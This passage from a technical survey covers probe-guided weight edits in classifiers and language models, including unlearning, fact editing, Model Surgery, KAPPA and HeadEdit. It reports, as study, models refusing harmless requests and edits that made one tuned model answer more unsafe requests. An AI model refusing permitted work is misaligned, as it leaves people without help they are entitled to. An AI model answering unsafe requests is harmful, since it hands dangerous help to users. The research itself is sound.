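The sums run over the layers before the last one. An information difference index (IDI) of 0 means that the hidden states carry no more of this information than those of a network retrained without the class, and an IDI of 1 means that all the extra information remains. A last-layer edit leaves I_unlearned equal to I_original at every earlier layer, so its IDI is exactly 1 whatever the new weights are.

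The leftover information can still be used to recognise the forgotten class. Jeon and colleagues gave several supposedly unlearned networks a new, randomly initialised last layer and trained only that layer on 2 percent of the original data. With some of the established unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten class returned to more than 82 percent, compared with at most 41 percent for a network that had never trained on that class. For the same reason, *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) tests unlearning with a linear probe on frozen hidden states as well as with the network's own answers.

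Edits deeper in a network can also leave the old information behind. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, studied ROME and MEMIT, two related methods for changing facts in language models. For example, an edit can make a model say that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. MEMIT can change many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. Because both methods alter weights inside the model, later hidden states change, and the old fact may be gone.

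Holmov and colleagues tested this by looking for a small set of weights that all the edits depend on. They trained a single binary mask that sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero. The mask was trained to make the original answer more likely than the new one while removing few weights and keeping the model's other behaviour close to the original. For ROME, they trained the mask on 3,000 edits and tested it on another 1,700. A reversal means that the model again assigns a higher probability to the original answer than to the new one.

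| Method and model | Weights removed from the edited layer (%) | Training edits reversed (%) | Unseen edits reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 83 | 82 |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 | 10.0 | 90 | 79 |
| ROME, Qwen-2.5 | 15.3 | 87 | 68 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 82 | 74 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8 | 87 | 78 |
| MEMIT, Qwen-2.5 | 7.9 | 88 | 70 |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2 percent of cases. The unseen edits are the most important test because training used the original answers to the other edits, so the mask could have supplied those answers itself. Reversals of unseen edits are much harder to explain this way, which suggests that the original facts were probably still in the model. However, a reversal only requires the model to prefer the original answer to the edited one. This is a fairly weak requirement, since a third answer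 may be more likely than both. On unseen edits, the masked model's top answer matched the original model's in 60 to 78 percent of cases.

Holmov and colleagues traced the effect to attention, which moves information between positions in a text. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the edited layer's contribution to the new answer's logit from 0.13 to 4.55, and later attention layers gave that signal far more weight than usual. The other layers after the edit processed original and edited facts in broadly similar ways. The mask removed the extra attention weight, and when it was active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. They conclude that the edits suppress the old facts without overwriting them, although they examined only these two methods.

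Experiment showed that the old facts survived ROME and MEMIT edits, whereas a last-layer edit is certain to preserve everything in h. This helps anyone who may want to undo the edit, but it is a serious weakness if the purpose was to remove private or dangerous information.

### Training after the edit

Memorised information in the hidden states could also help the old behaviour return. To test what happens when training continues, Ketha and Ramaswamy trained each network on corrupted labels for 40 epochs, replaced its last layer with VeLPIC's vectors, and trained it for 60 more epochs on the same corrupted data.

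Test accuracy usually rose at the edit. In many of the networks it then declined, though typically not as far as it would have without the edit. The CNNs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST kept most of the improvement at low and moderate corruption degrees. In the CNN on CIFAR-10, the improvement was brief, and accuracy then followed much the same path as the unedited network's. The MLP on CIFAR-10 at 80 percent corruption finished with lower accuracy than it would have without the edit. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

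The formula for cross-entropy training helps to explain the decline. For a training image with label y, the gradient for the row of class c is

(P(c) − 1[y = c])h

where P(c) is the probability the network gives to class c. Suppose a picture of a 3 has the wrong label "7". If the network has memorised that label and gives it a probability of 99.9 percent, the factor in front of h for the "7" row is −0.001, and training barely changes the row. If the edited network gives "7" a probability of only 10 percent, the factor is −0.9, which is 900 times as large. The edit turns the wrong labels back into errors, and training on those labels starts to correct them again.

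Images with correct labels also produce gradients if the edited network gives their labels low probabilities, as it may when its rows have length one. These gradients push the network towards the right answers, which may partly explain why some networks kept their improvement. The experiment did not separate the two effects.

The original guarantee no longer holds once training changes the last layer or any layer before it, because the rows of W and the hidden states may then differ from those VeLPIC used. The obvious precaution is to make the edit after all training on the corrupted data has finished. Further training on clean data might well have a different effect, but this experiment did not include it.

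Ketha and Ramaswamy also applied VeLPIC at each epoch to the networks with and without the edit. The highest accuracy at any point in training usually came from VeLPIC on a well-chosen layer of the unedited network. Running the probe alongside the network can therefore be more accurate than the edit, particularly when the best layer is not the last one. However, choosing that layer requires some correctly labelled examples.

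### Where the method remains untested

The networks in these experiments have from about 344,000 to 40 million parameters. Ketha and Ramaswamy say it is not yet clear how their results depend on the network's design or the dataset. They ask whether designs as different as ResNet and AlexNet need fundamentally different methods for removing the effects of memorised labels.

The amount of label noise is also uncertain. According to estimates cited in the paper, between 8 and 38.5 percent of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong. With ten classes and random replacement, that corresponds to corruption degrees of about 9 to 43 percent. The largest gaps between probe and network appeared above that range, and the edit harmed ResNet-18 most within it. Real labelling mistakes also may not be random.

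Ketha and Ramaswamy studied only training sets with wrong labels, not ones with corrupted images, which networks can also memorise. They also did not test any transformers, such as the small ones in which Du and colleagues found hidden correct answers.

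## 2023–2026: Probe-guided edits in language models

The last layer of a digit classifier has ten rows, one for each digit, and a probe's ten class vectors can replace them. A language model's last layer has a row for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and scores them all again for each token of a reply. Some answers still have their own row, such as the digit "3" in reply to a counting question, but most behaviour that people want to change involves many tokens. A refusal can begin with "I", "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", and so can a helpful reply. A probe that separates harmful requests from harmless ones provides one direction in the space of hidden states, but it doesn't determine how that direction should change each token's score.

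Each row is also used in many contexts. An edit to the row for "3" made for counting also affects dates, prices and page numbers. Each new token depends on the tokens the model has already produced, so changing a single token near the start can change the rest of the reply.

### Right answers that the output misses

The small transformers of Du and colleagues held correct answers that they did not output. Larger pretrained models show a similar gap when they fail to repeat an answer given in the prompt. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) call this a procedural hallucination. In one of their tasks, the prompt sets KEY1 to a word such as "apple" and then KEY2 to another, such as "banana", with filler text after each. The model must then give the value of KEY1. In a second task, the prompt gives one key several values in turn, and the model must give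 the first. The answer is always one of about 50 words, each a single token.

A model can fail here in two ways. If the highest logit belongs to a token outside the 50 words, the model has not given an answer of the right kind at all. If the highest logit belongs to one of the 50 but not to the right one, the model has picked the wrong word. Karim and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the final layer's hidden states on trials of the latter kind, using Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters:

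| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy (%) | Probe's accuracy on wrong-word errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0 | 73.9 |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0 | 39.0 |
| One key, several values | 256 | 6.9 | 35.4 |
| One key, several values | 512 | 0.0 | 12.4 |

The probe scored above the roughly 2 percent expected from guessing in all four settings, but the widely quoted 74 percent comes from the best one. In that setting, a probe halfway through the network scored only 8.3 percent, so the right word became decodable at the last position late in the computation.

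These probes are not ready to replace the last layer. Karim and colleagues fitted them only on trials that the model got wrong, so their accuracy on other trials is unknown, and a new last layer would have to handle both. The tasks are also artificial. Earlier layers contribute to the errors too. When the researchers copied activity from successful runs into failed ones, late attention layers tended to restore the right word and late MLP layers to corrupt it. Changing the prompt also worked. With 1,024 filler tokens, Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 two-key trials right, but got 399 right when the prompt restated the correct value every 128 tokens.

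### The unembedding bottleneck

Counting is a good test of a last-layer edit because each small number has its own token. In *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, a 2026 workshop paper, Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues report that language models compute single-digit counts correctly and keep them linearly decodable through the final layer. But the digit tokens' unembedding vectors are orthogonal to the directions that encode the count, so moving the final hidden state along those directions doesn't change the digits' logits.

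Sunnam and colleagues used a probe to guide a correction to the unembedding matrix. They made the correction with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank matrix and adds it to an existing one. The correction restored counting accuracy by up to 80 percent across six models, while changing about 0.001 percent of the parameters and preserving general capabilities.

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, found the same geometry but a less encouraging result for the edit. Qwen3-8B read passages about animals and answered questions such as how many cats they mentioned. A linear probe's predicted count, rounded to the nearest digit, was right 98.7 percent of the time. The cosine between the probe's direction and the vectors for number tokens was at most 0.032 at every layer. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.012,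 so a low value alone proves little. For comparison, Garcia fitted a probe for the token the model was about to output, and its cosine was about 0.1.

A probe that predicts a number can be converted into rows of the last-layer weight matrix, by the same algebra as the nearest-class-mean probe. If ĉ = w·h + b is the predicted count, the nearest whole number k is the one with the largest kĉ − k²/2. If the probe reads the last hidden state, the highest-scoring of nine rows kw with biases kb − k²/2 would therefore match the probe's prediction, rounded to a digit from 1 to 9. However, many language models have no biases in their last layer. The equivalence proof also covers only a full replacement of the matrix, and in Qwen3-8B any of the other 151,927 rows could still score higher than these nine.

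Garcia's edit trained the nine digit rows directly and left everything else alone. That changed 9 × 4,096 = 36,864 stored weights. The table compares it with LoRA on part of the attention layers, which trained 7.67 million parameters:

| Method | Best digit is right (%) | Best token in the vocabulary is right (%) | Free generation is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 13.7 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
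| Nine digit rows trained | 60.7 | 60.3 | 0.0 |
| LoRA on attention layers | 96.0 | 91.7 | 83.1 |
| Rounded probe, run alongside | 98.7 | – | 96.0 |

The first column ignores every token except the nine digits. For the second column, Garcia trained the digit rows with a different objective, which pushed the right digit's logit above that of the strongest competing token. With the ordinary objective, the edited model chose well among digits but never answered correctly when it could generate any token, because spaces, line breaks and punctuation had higher logits. Restricting generation to digits brought accuracy back to 59.2 percent.

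Row length explains part of this failure. The digit rows average 1.455 in length, compared with 1.638 for the whole vocabulary. In a separate test, Garcia tripled the length of the digit rows without changing their direction, which lets a digit outscore other tokens but doesn't change which digit scores highest. Accuracy with the whole vocabulary rose from 0 to 26.5 percent, almost exactly the accuracy among digits alone in that test.

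LoRA on the attention layers did better because it made the count easier to read before the last layer received it. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) likewise attributes failure on a simple counting task to how the model routes information internally. Sunnam and colleagues' result is more favourable to editing the unembedding matrix, but Garcia's result shows that success on a single restricted token may not carry over to ordinary text.

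The size of the gap also depends heavily on the prompt. On more natural counting questions, the unedited Qwen3-8B chose the right digit 88.7 percent of the time. Output rows trained on the artificial prompts reduced its accuracy in chat format from 91 to 45.6 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the rows for the answer letters were already much more closely aligned with the probe's directions. Retraining output rows for that test lowered accuracy from 70.2 to 55.6 percent.

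### Model Surgery

Behaviour such as toxicity has no small set of rows to retrain. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Model Surgery*, used a probe to change stored weights in earlier layers instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Run texts labelled toxic or non-toxic through the model, average each text's hidden states over its tokens, and fit a linear probe to the averages. On new texts, the probe was right about 90 percent of the time.
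2. Compare the probe's vector w for toxic text with the rows of the model's *gate* matrices. Each row controls how active one neuron is. Select the rows that point most nearly in the opposite direction to w.
3. Add αw to each selected row, where α sets the strength of the edit, and save the new weights.

If x is the vector that enters a gate matrix and v is one of its rows, the neuron's activity depends on v·x. After the edit it depends on

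(v + αw)·x = v·x + α(w·x)

A neuron whose row points away from w normally stays inactive when x resembles toxic text. The added term is large exactly then, so the neuron activates and contributes to the next hidden state. Wang and colleagues expected these contributions to move the hidden state away from toxic text, and their measurements support this.

Model Surgery edited 16,384 of the 352,256 gate rows in LLaMA2-7B, or about 67 million weights. The share of toxic output fell from 51.4 to 5.17 percent on one set of difficult prompts and from 79.1 to 39.9 percent on a second benchmark. The average score on four tests of general ability fell from 35.9 to 34.9. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, reduced toxicity on the first set somewhat less, to 8.5 percent, but kept the average score slightly higher, at 35.6. Model Surgery took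 half an hour on one GPU, compared with almost seven hours for DPO.

In another comparison, subtracting a toxicity probe's vector from the output of the last block reduced toxicity to 15.9 percent, but the average ability score fell to 21.6. The score may have fallen so far because a fixed vector this close to the output shifts the logits in much the same way for every token, whereas the gate edit varies with x.

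Model Surgery uses the probe only to find a direction. Many nonlinear steps follow the edited rows, so nothing guarantees that the model's output will agree with the probe.

### KAPPA

In 2023, inference-time intervention steered models by pushing every hidden state in the same way along probe directions. KAPPA, introduced in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025), makes the push depend on the question and does not change the stored weights.

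The questions have two options. At a chosen layer, Park and colleagues fit two logistic-regression probes to the same hidden states. The "knowledge" probe learns to predict the correct option, and the "prediction" probe learns to predict the option that the model will choose. Write their weight vectors as u_k and u_p and their biases as b_k and b_p. KAPPA looks for the smallest change to h that makes the prediction probe's score equal the knowledge probe's original score:

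u_p·h′ + b_p = u_k·h + b_k

Any movement at right angles to u_p would make the change larger without affecting the score on the left. The smallest change is therefore a multiple of u_p, and solving for that multiple gives

h′ = h + [(u_k·h + b_k) − (u_p·h + b_p)] u_p / ‖u_p‖²

Suppose h = (−1, 3), u_k = (0, 1), u_p = (2, 0) and both biases are zero. The knowledge score is 3 and the prediction score is −2, so the probes indicate opposite options. The difference is 5 and ‖u_p‖² is 4, which gives h′ = (−1, 3) + 1.25 × (2, 0) = (1.5, 3). The prediction score is now 3. If the scores had agreed initially, h would not have changed.

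The formula contains only sums and products with fixed vectors. At the last hidden state, an engineer could therefore store it as a rank-one edit with

ΔW = (Wu_p)(u_k − u_p)ᵀ / ‖u_p‖²

and a change of (b_k − b_p)Wu_p / ‖u_p‖² to the biases. Park and colleagues apply KAPPA at earlier layers, where this shortcut into W does not exist. They also use a more general version whose target is w times the knowledge score plus β times its sign, where w and β are adjustable numbers. The sign jumps from −1 to 1, so no fixed matrix can reproduce that version when β is not zero.

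The accuracies below are for KAPPA at six layers. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and ARC is a collection of science questions. Park and colleagues reduced every question to two options.

| Model and questions | Unedited (%) | Fixed steering (%) | KAPPA (%) | Knowledge probe (%) | LoRA fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, BBH | 50.9 | 50.1 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 79.2 |
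| Llama-2, MMLU | 63.6 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 68.4 | 75.6 |
| Llama-2, ARC | 74.1 | 74.2 | 75.8 | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| Qwen-2.5, BBH | 71.1 | 71.0 | 74.3 | 81.0 | 86.1 |
| Qwen-2.5, MMLU | 80.8 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 84.1 | 84.6 |
| Qwen-2.5, ARC | 91.9 | 92.0 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 94.6 |

KAPPA worked best by far for Llama-2 on BBH. The unedited model was barely better than guessing, and KAPPA recovered 19.9 of the 21.9 points between its accuracy and the probe's. For Qwen-2.5 on the same questions, KAPPA recovered only 3.2 of 9.9 points. The prediction probe only estimates what the model will choose, so aligning the probe's score does not ensure that the model's choice will change to match.

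The name "knowledge probe" may also overstate what the probe finds in the model. The probe is trained on correct answers, so some of what it finds may come from those labels, as with the MASC subspaces that Ketha and Ramaswamy built from true labels. Fine-tuning on the same labels was more accurate in all six comparisons, so someone who has the labels and the resources to train the model would usually get better results by fine-tuning.

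Probes transferred poorly between question sets. On BBH, probes fitted to the other two sets raised Llama-2's accuracy from 50.9 percent to at most 54.9. Probes fitted to BBH lowered its accuracy on MMLU from 63.6 to 61.6 percent when KAPPA acted at six layers. On questions that required a written answer instead of a choice between options, KAPPA raised accuracy from 25.0 to 29.1 percent, compared with 36.0 percent for fine-tuning.

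A change made in the middle of a network can also fade before it reaches the output. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was, and tried to shift the ratings by steering. Adding a linear probe's vector at one layer had little effect because later layers corrected for it. Adding probe vectors at seven layers worked, as did adding, at one layer, the difference between the average hidden states of two contrasting sets of texts. The risk of fading thus depends on the vector as well as the layer. For Llama-2 on BBH, KAPPA was nearly as good at one layer as at six. A change to the last hidden state avoids this risk because no later layers can undo it.

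### HeadEdit

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, made their correction at that point. The October 2026 paper covers three kinds of error: refusing harmless requests, calling an external tool when the model could answer without it, and giving up a correct fact when the user disputes it. HeadEdit computes its correction without training the model:

1. For each of a set of prompts, collect an undesirable completion and a desirable one. For tool use, these are an unnecessary tool call and a correct direct answer, both produced by the model itself.
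2. Run the model on the prompt followed by each completion. Record the last hidden states, after the final normalisation, and summarise them as one vector per completion.
3. Subtract the desirable completion's vector from the undesirable one's. Then subtract the average of all these differences from each of them.
4. Use singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular unit directions along which the differences vary most. Keep the first one, two, four or eight as the columns of a matrix V.
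5. When the model produces the first token of a reply, change its last hidden state h to (I − αVVᵀ)h, where I is the identity matrix.

The product VVᵀh is the part of h that lies in the chosen subspace. An α between 0 and 1 shrinks that part, α = 1 removes it, and a larger α reverses it. If h = (3, 2) and V has the single column (1, 0), the result is (1.5, 2) for α = 0.5, (0, 2) for α = 1 and (−3, 2) for α = 2.

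Multiplying by the unembedding matrix gives the new logits:

W(I − αVVᵀ)h = Wh − α(WV)(Vᵀh)

At this token, the model behaves as if its last-layer weights were W(I − αVVᵀ), although the stored matrix is still W. The vector Vᵀh contains at most eight numbers, which differ from prompt to prompt, and each column of WV specifies how one of them shifts every token's score. With HeadEdit, nobody has to choose among 100,000 tokens, because the existing rows of W determine which scores rise and which fall.

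Editing one token can be enough because the rest of the reply depends on it. When asked for quiet, legal places for a private moment, Qwen3-4B began with "I'm unable to" and refused. With the edit, it began with "When" and offered suggestions.

Subtracting the average difference in step 3 removes features that all the pairs share, such as tone or format, but it can remove part of the behaviour itself. For tool use in Llama-3.2-3B, He and colleagues had to put the average direction back into V. Because v and −v give the same matrix, VVᵀ does not distinguish the desirable end of a direction from the undesirable one. The number of directions and the value of α are chosen using results on a separate development set.

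### What HeadEdit gained

Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and task:

| Model | Tool use (%) | Refusals (%) | Disputed facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0 → 66.1 | 60.6 → 71.6 | 37.8 → 47.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.0 → 54.9 | 65.7 → 70.3 | 25.3 → 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.2 → 67.0 | 85.1 → 86.9 | 42.7 → 49.4 |

Accuracy on tool use covers both necessary and unnecessary calls, and accuracy on refusals covers both unsafe requests that the model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. Of five methods that leave the weights unchanged, HeadEdit was the most accurate in seven of the nine settings and second in the other two. In a test on refusals, it improved on the unedited model with only 50 pairs of completions. It did not measurably slow generation.

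DPO, trained on the same pairs through LoRA, did better in four settings, including all three for disputed facts, and HeadEdit did better in five. The two methods change the logits quite differently. For Qwen3-4B, the cosine between their corrections was only 0.19. However, Vᵀh from the untuned model predicted 57 percent of the variation in DPO's logit changes on new prompts, so the subspace contains information relevant to both methods.

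V is not a probe, and He and colleagues used probes mainly to study why the edit worked. On the tool-use task, they fitted one linear probe to the full last hidden state and another to the eight numbers in Vᵀh, both to predict whether a tool was necessary. Given one task that needs a tool and one that does not, the full probe ranked them correctly 93.9 percent of the time and the eight-number probe 81.0 percent. Eight random directions gave 71.1 percent. They then counted how many of the unedited model's errors the edit repaired:

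| Which probes were right | Errors repaired (%) |
|---|---|
| Both | 56.8 |
| Only the probe on the full hidden state | 36.9 |
| Neither | 16.0 |

HeadEdit works best where the right decision can be decoded from the directions it changes, but it transfers a probe's decisions much less effectively than copying the probe into a classifier. Even where both probes were right, 43 percent of the errors remained, whereas replacing the whole last layer would have corrected all of them. HeadEdit changes how strongly the existing rows respond to a few directions, and that response may not match the probe's.

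With enough random directions, a probe could predict the model's behaviour fairly well, but editing along them had almost no effect, even when He and colleagues made the logit changes equally large. This is further evidence that being able to decode information from a model does not necessarily make that information useful for controlling it.

### What HeadEdit cost

The edit also made the models skip some necessary tool calls. Qwen3-4B made 99.7 percent of the necessary calls without the edit and 80.9 percent with it. The share fell from 98.3 to 86.6 percent for Llama-3.2-3B and from 42.2 to 38.7 percent for Gemma-3-4B. Qwen3-4B's accuracy figures imply that about 44 percent of the test tasks needed no tool. In 1,000 tasks with the same mix, the edit would prevent about 197 unnecessary calls by Qwen3-4B and lose about 106 necessary ones. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, but an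 unnecessary call may waste only a little time, while a missing one can leave the user with a wrong answer.

Reversing part of h may contribute to this loss. When α is above 1, the edit reverses it for every prompt, including those where that part already favoured the right decision.

Each untuned model, however, refused exactly the same share of unsafe requests as before. He and colleagues had required that the chosen settings not lower this share on the development set.

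The protection did not always hold after further training. Applying the same subspaces and settings to models already tuned with DPO raised accuracy in six of nine cases and lowered it in three. In the tuned Qwen3-4B, the tool-use edit reduced unnecessary calls from 92.8 to 43.1 percent, but the share of necessary calls that the model made also fell, from 99.6 to 73.8 percent. The refusal edit raised the share of requests that the model answered from 67.9 to 71.0 percent for harmless requests and from 25.0 to 38.6 percent for unsafe ones, and overall accuracy fell. In the tuned Gemma and Llama models, unsafe answers became less common. An edit chosen for one version of a model evidently needs a new safety test on the next version.

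He and colleagues also tested the edited models on two unrelated benchmarks, MATH-500 (competition mathematics problems) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). For Qwen3-4B, four of the six results changed by no more than 1.1 percent. The other two came from the edit for disputed facts, which lowered accuracy by 5.2 percent on MATH-500 and raised it by 3.8 percent on GPQA-Diamond. For Gemma and Llama, no MATH-500 result changed by more than 0.8 points. On GPQA-Diamond, the edits raised Gemma's average accuracy by 1.4 to 1.9 points and lowered Llama's by 0.6 to 3.2 points.

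### Saving HeadEdit as a weight edit

An engineer could compute W(I − αVVᵀ) once and save it in place of W. If the model outputs a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer, the saved matrix gives the same logits as HeadEdit. The same would be true of longer replies if HeadEdit acted at every token.

In these experiments, HeadEdit acts only at the first token of a reply, whereas a saved matrix would apply to every token. A correction meant to decide between answering and calling a tool would then alter every later word, number and line of code. The good results on mathematics and science do not cover this case, because the original matrix produced every token after the first. He et al. also found that the later parts of edited replies remained probable under the unedited model, but that model had generated them. Large values of α would be a particular concern. The search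 for tool-use settings went up to α = 16, which reverses the chosen part of h and makes it 15 times as large.

Saving the matrix would also make the edit affect every prompt. If software applies the edits instead, it can use the refusal edit in one product and the tool-use edit in another, or switch both off for mathematics. Saving two edits means multiplying W by two correction matrices, and the result depends on their order unless their subspaces are identical or at right angles.

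Some models use the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to produce the logits. Overwriting it would also change the input vectors, and therefore the hidden states. To avoid this, the engineer would need to store a separate copy for the output.

The edit would at least be reversible in most cases. When α is not 1, multiplying the saved matrix by

I + [α/(1 − α)]VVᵀ

restores W, apart from rounding errors. At α = 1, the saved matrix no longer responds to the chosen directions at all, and only a backup of the original weights can bring that response back.

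## Side effects on other inputs

HeadEdit's correction acted on every prompt, which caused Qwen3-4B to skip some necessary tool calls. An edit to the last-layer weights W also acts on every input, because every input passes through them.

Let D be the matrix that an edit adds to W (ΔW in the earlier formulas). The new logits are Wh + Dh, so an input keeps its old logits only if Dh = 0. If the edit adds a vector d to a single row, this means h must be orthogonal to d. Few inputs meet this condition exactly. In a network with a ReLU just before the last layer, h has no negative coordinates, so two hidden states are orthogonal only if no coordinate is positive in both. If an engineer builds d from one image's hidden state, the edit therefore changes a logit for every image whose hidden state is positive in any of the same coordinates.

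### When an answer survives

A small shift in the logits may leave the top answer unchanged. Let a be the network's original answer for h, let b be any other class, and let d_a and d_b be their rows in D. The old margin of a over b is z_a − z_b. The edit adds d_a·h to one logit and d_b·h to the other, so the answer survives if, for every other class b,

z_a − z_b > (d_b − d_a)·h

If the edit also changes the biases, the change in b's bias minus the change in a's bias goes on the right-hand side.

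A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The answer is therefore certain to survive if, for every b,

z_a − z_b > ‖d_b − d_a‖‖h‖

The real shift can be far smaller than this bound allows, because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. An edit that replaces the whole matrix, as VeLPIC's does, changes the rows so much that the bound can guarantee an unchanged answer for only a few inputs.

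For example, a last layer with no biases might have the row (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". The hidden state (3, 4) gives "dog", but the right answer is "cat". The shortest change to the "cat" row that raises its logit by 2 for this input is 2 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.24, 0.32), which has length 0.4.

| Last hidden state | Old logits (cat, dog) | Margin of "dog" | Added to "cat" | Bound on the addition | New answer |
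|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3, 4 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Cat, as intended |
| (1, 2) | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.89 | Dog |
| (4, 5) | 4, 5 | 1 | 2.56 | 2.56 | Cat, a side effect |
| (0, 5) | 0, 5 | 5 | 1.60 | 2.00 | Dog |

The inputs (1, 2) and (4, 5) have the same margin, but the edit changes the network's answer only for (4, 5), mainly because it is a much longer vector.

### Protecting chosen inputs

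Engineers can limit the damage by allowing only edits with Dh = 0 for a chosen set of protected inputs. Suppose the engineer in the example wants to protect (4, 5). The change to the "cat" row must then be at right angles to (4, 5) and still add 2 for (3, 4). Only (−10, 8) meets both conditions. It is 32 times as long as the original change, and it adds 6 to the "cat" logit for (1, 2) and 40 for (0, 5), so the network now wrongly classifies both as "cat".

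If the engineer also protects (1, 2), no edit is possible, because the two protected states span the plane and only the zero vector is at right angles to both. If the last hidden state has d coordinates, a nonzero D can protect at most d − 1 linearly independent states. In the fully connected MNIST network, the last hidden state has 2,048 coordinates, far fewer than the 60,000 training images. In a language model, every token of a protected text contributes a hidden state, so about 3,000 words of English could span all 4,096 dimensions of the last hidden state in a model like Qwen3-8B.

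Real hidden states often vary mostly along a few directions. In the CelebA task of Stromberg and colleagues, three directions covered 99 percent of the variance. An engineer can protect the most heavily used directions and edit along the rest, but this protects other inputs only approximately. If the input that needs correcting has only a small component along the remaining directions, the edit has to be large, like (−10, 8).

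Requiring Dh = 0 is stricter than necessary if only the top answer matters. The margin conditions are linear inequalities in the entries of D, and quadratic programming, a standard method, can find the smallest D that satisfies them all, if one exists. In the example, no last-layer edit can correct (3, 4) and keep the answers for both (4, 5) and (1, 2). The state (3, 4) is two-thirds of (4, 5) plus one-third of (1, 2), and a linear layer that answers "dog" for two hidden states also answers "dog" for any weighted average of them.

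### A least-squares compromise

When full protection is impossible, an engineer can accept small changes on the protected inputs in exchange for most of the wanted correction. Let the columns of T be the hidden states to correct (the targets), let the columns of P be the protected ones, and let R hold the wanted logit changes, with one column per target. The compromise minimises

‖DT − R‖² + k‖DP‖²

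where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term measures how far the edit misses its targets, the second measures how much it disturbs the protected inputs, and k sets the strength of protection. Setting the derivative to zero gives D(TTᵀ + kPPᵀ) = RTᵀ, and therefore

D = RTᵀ(TTᵀ + kPPᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists if the target and protected states together span the space. If they don't, adding a small multiple of the identity matrix inside the brackets makes the matrix invertible.

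In the example, (3, 4) is the target, and (4, 5) and (1, 2) are protected. All three have a margin of 1, so an addition above 1 changes an input's answer to "cat".

| k | Added for (3, 4) | Added for (4, 5) | Added for (1, 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.83 | 2.20 | 1.10 | Corrects the target, changes both protected answers |
| 0.2 | 1.47 | 1.76 | 0.88 | Corrects the target, changes one protected answer |
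| 1 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.43 | Changes no answers |

Fact-editing methods for language models use the same algebra. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of the same objective, storing new associations while preserving old ones. ROME requires the edited matrix to give exactly the wanted output for the new fact, while MEMIT accepts a least-squares error. MEMIT's paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), estimated the term that preserves old associations from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text and gave it a weight of 15,000 for GPT-J.

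*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty with a restriction. It collects the vectors for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, finds the directions in which these vectors have almost no component, and computes an edit that acts only along those directions. Almost no direction is completely unused, so *AlphaEdit* counts a direction as free if its eigenvalue in PPᵀ is at most 0.01. A further term protects facts added by earlier edits.

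MEMIT and AlphaEdit change feed-forward matrices inside the network, such as those in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, not the unembedding matrix. Their formulas apply to any matrix multiplication, including the last layer's. The effects on the output are less comparable, because Dh is the change in the logits at the last layer, while later layers can amplify or weaken a change made in the middle of the network.

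### How to measure side effects

Before saving the edit, an engineer can store a sample of last hidden states and check the margin condition on all of them with one matrix multiplication. The result depends on which inputs are in the sample.

*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of sample. Its method stops a model from reproducing a memorised passage when the prompt contains the words before it. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activity, to the hidden state. The method changes a few of these vectors so that they stop promoting a memorised token. It doesn't change the unembedding matrix, but it is closer to a last-layer edit than most fact editing is. With a limit of five vector changes per passage, 91 percent of the changes to the language model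 OLMo-7B were in its last eight layers and 44 percent were in the final one.

The new vectors are another least-squares solution. The target is a change in one token's score and no change in the others, but 4,096 coordinates cannot control 50,304 scores independently. Averaged over the vocabulary, the solution achieves only 4,096/50,304, or about 8 percent, of the target change. Editing the token's own row in the unembedding matrix avoids this limit and changes only that token's logit, but does so in every context.

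Hakimi and colleagues tested 634 memorised passages and restored the original weights after each edit. Their *same-target controls* are other texts in which the unedited model correctly predicts one of the targeted tokens, and damage is the share of these predictions that become wrong. On random texts, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p_old log(p_old / p_new)

where the sum runs over all tokens and the result is zero if the edit leaves every probability the same. They also ran three benchmarks, covering sentence completion, science questions and factual questions. For comparison, they ran REVS, an earlier method that makes about 376 vector changes per passage.

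| Method | Passages still recoverable (%) | Same-target damage (%) | Divergence on random texts | Largest benchmark loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output Vector Editing, up to 5 changes | 24.45 | 19.31 | 0.0004 | 0.34 |
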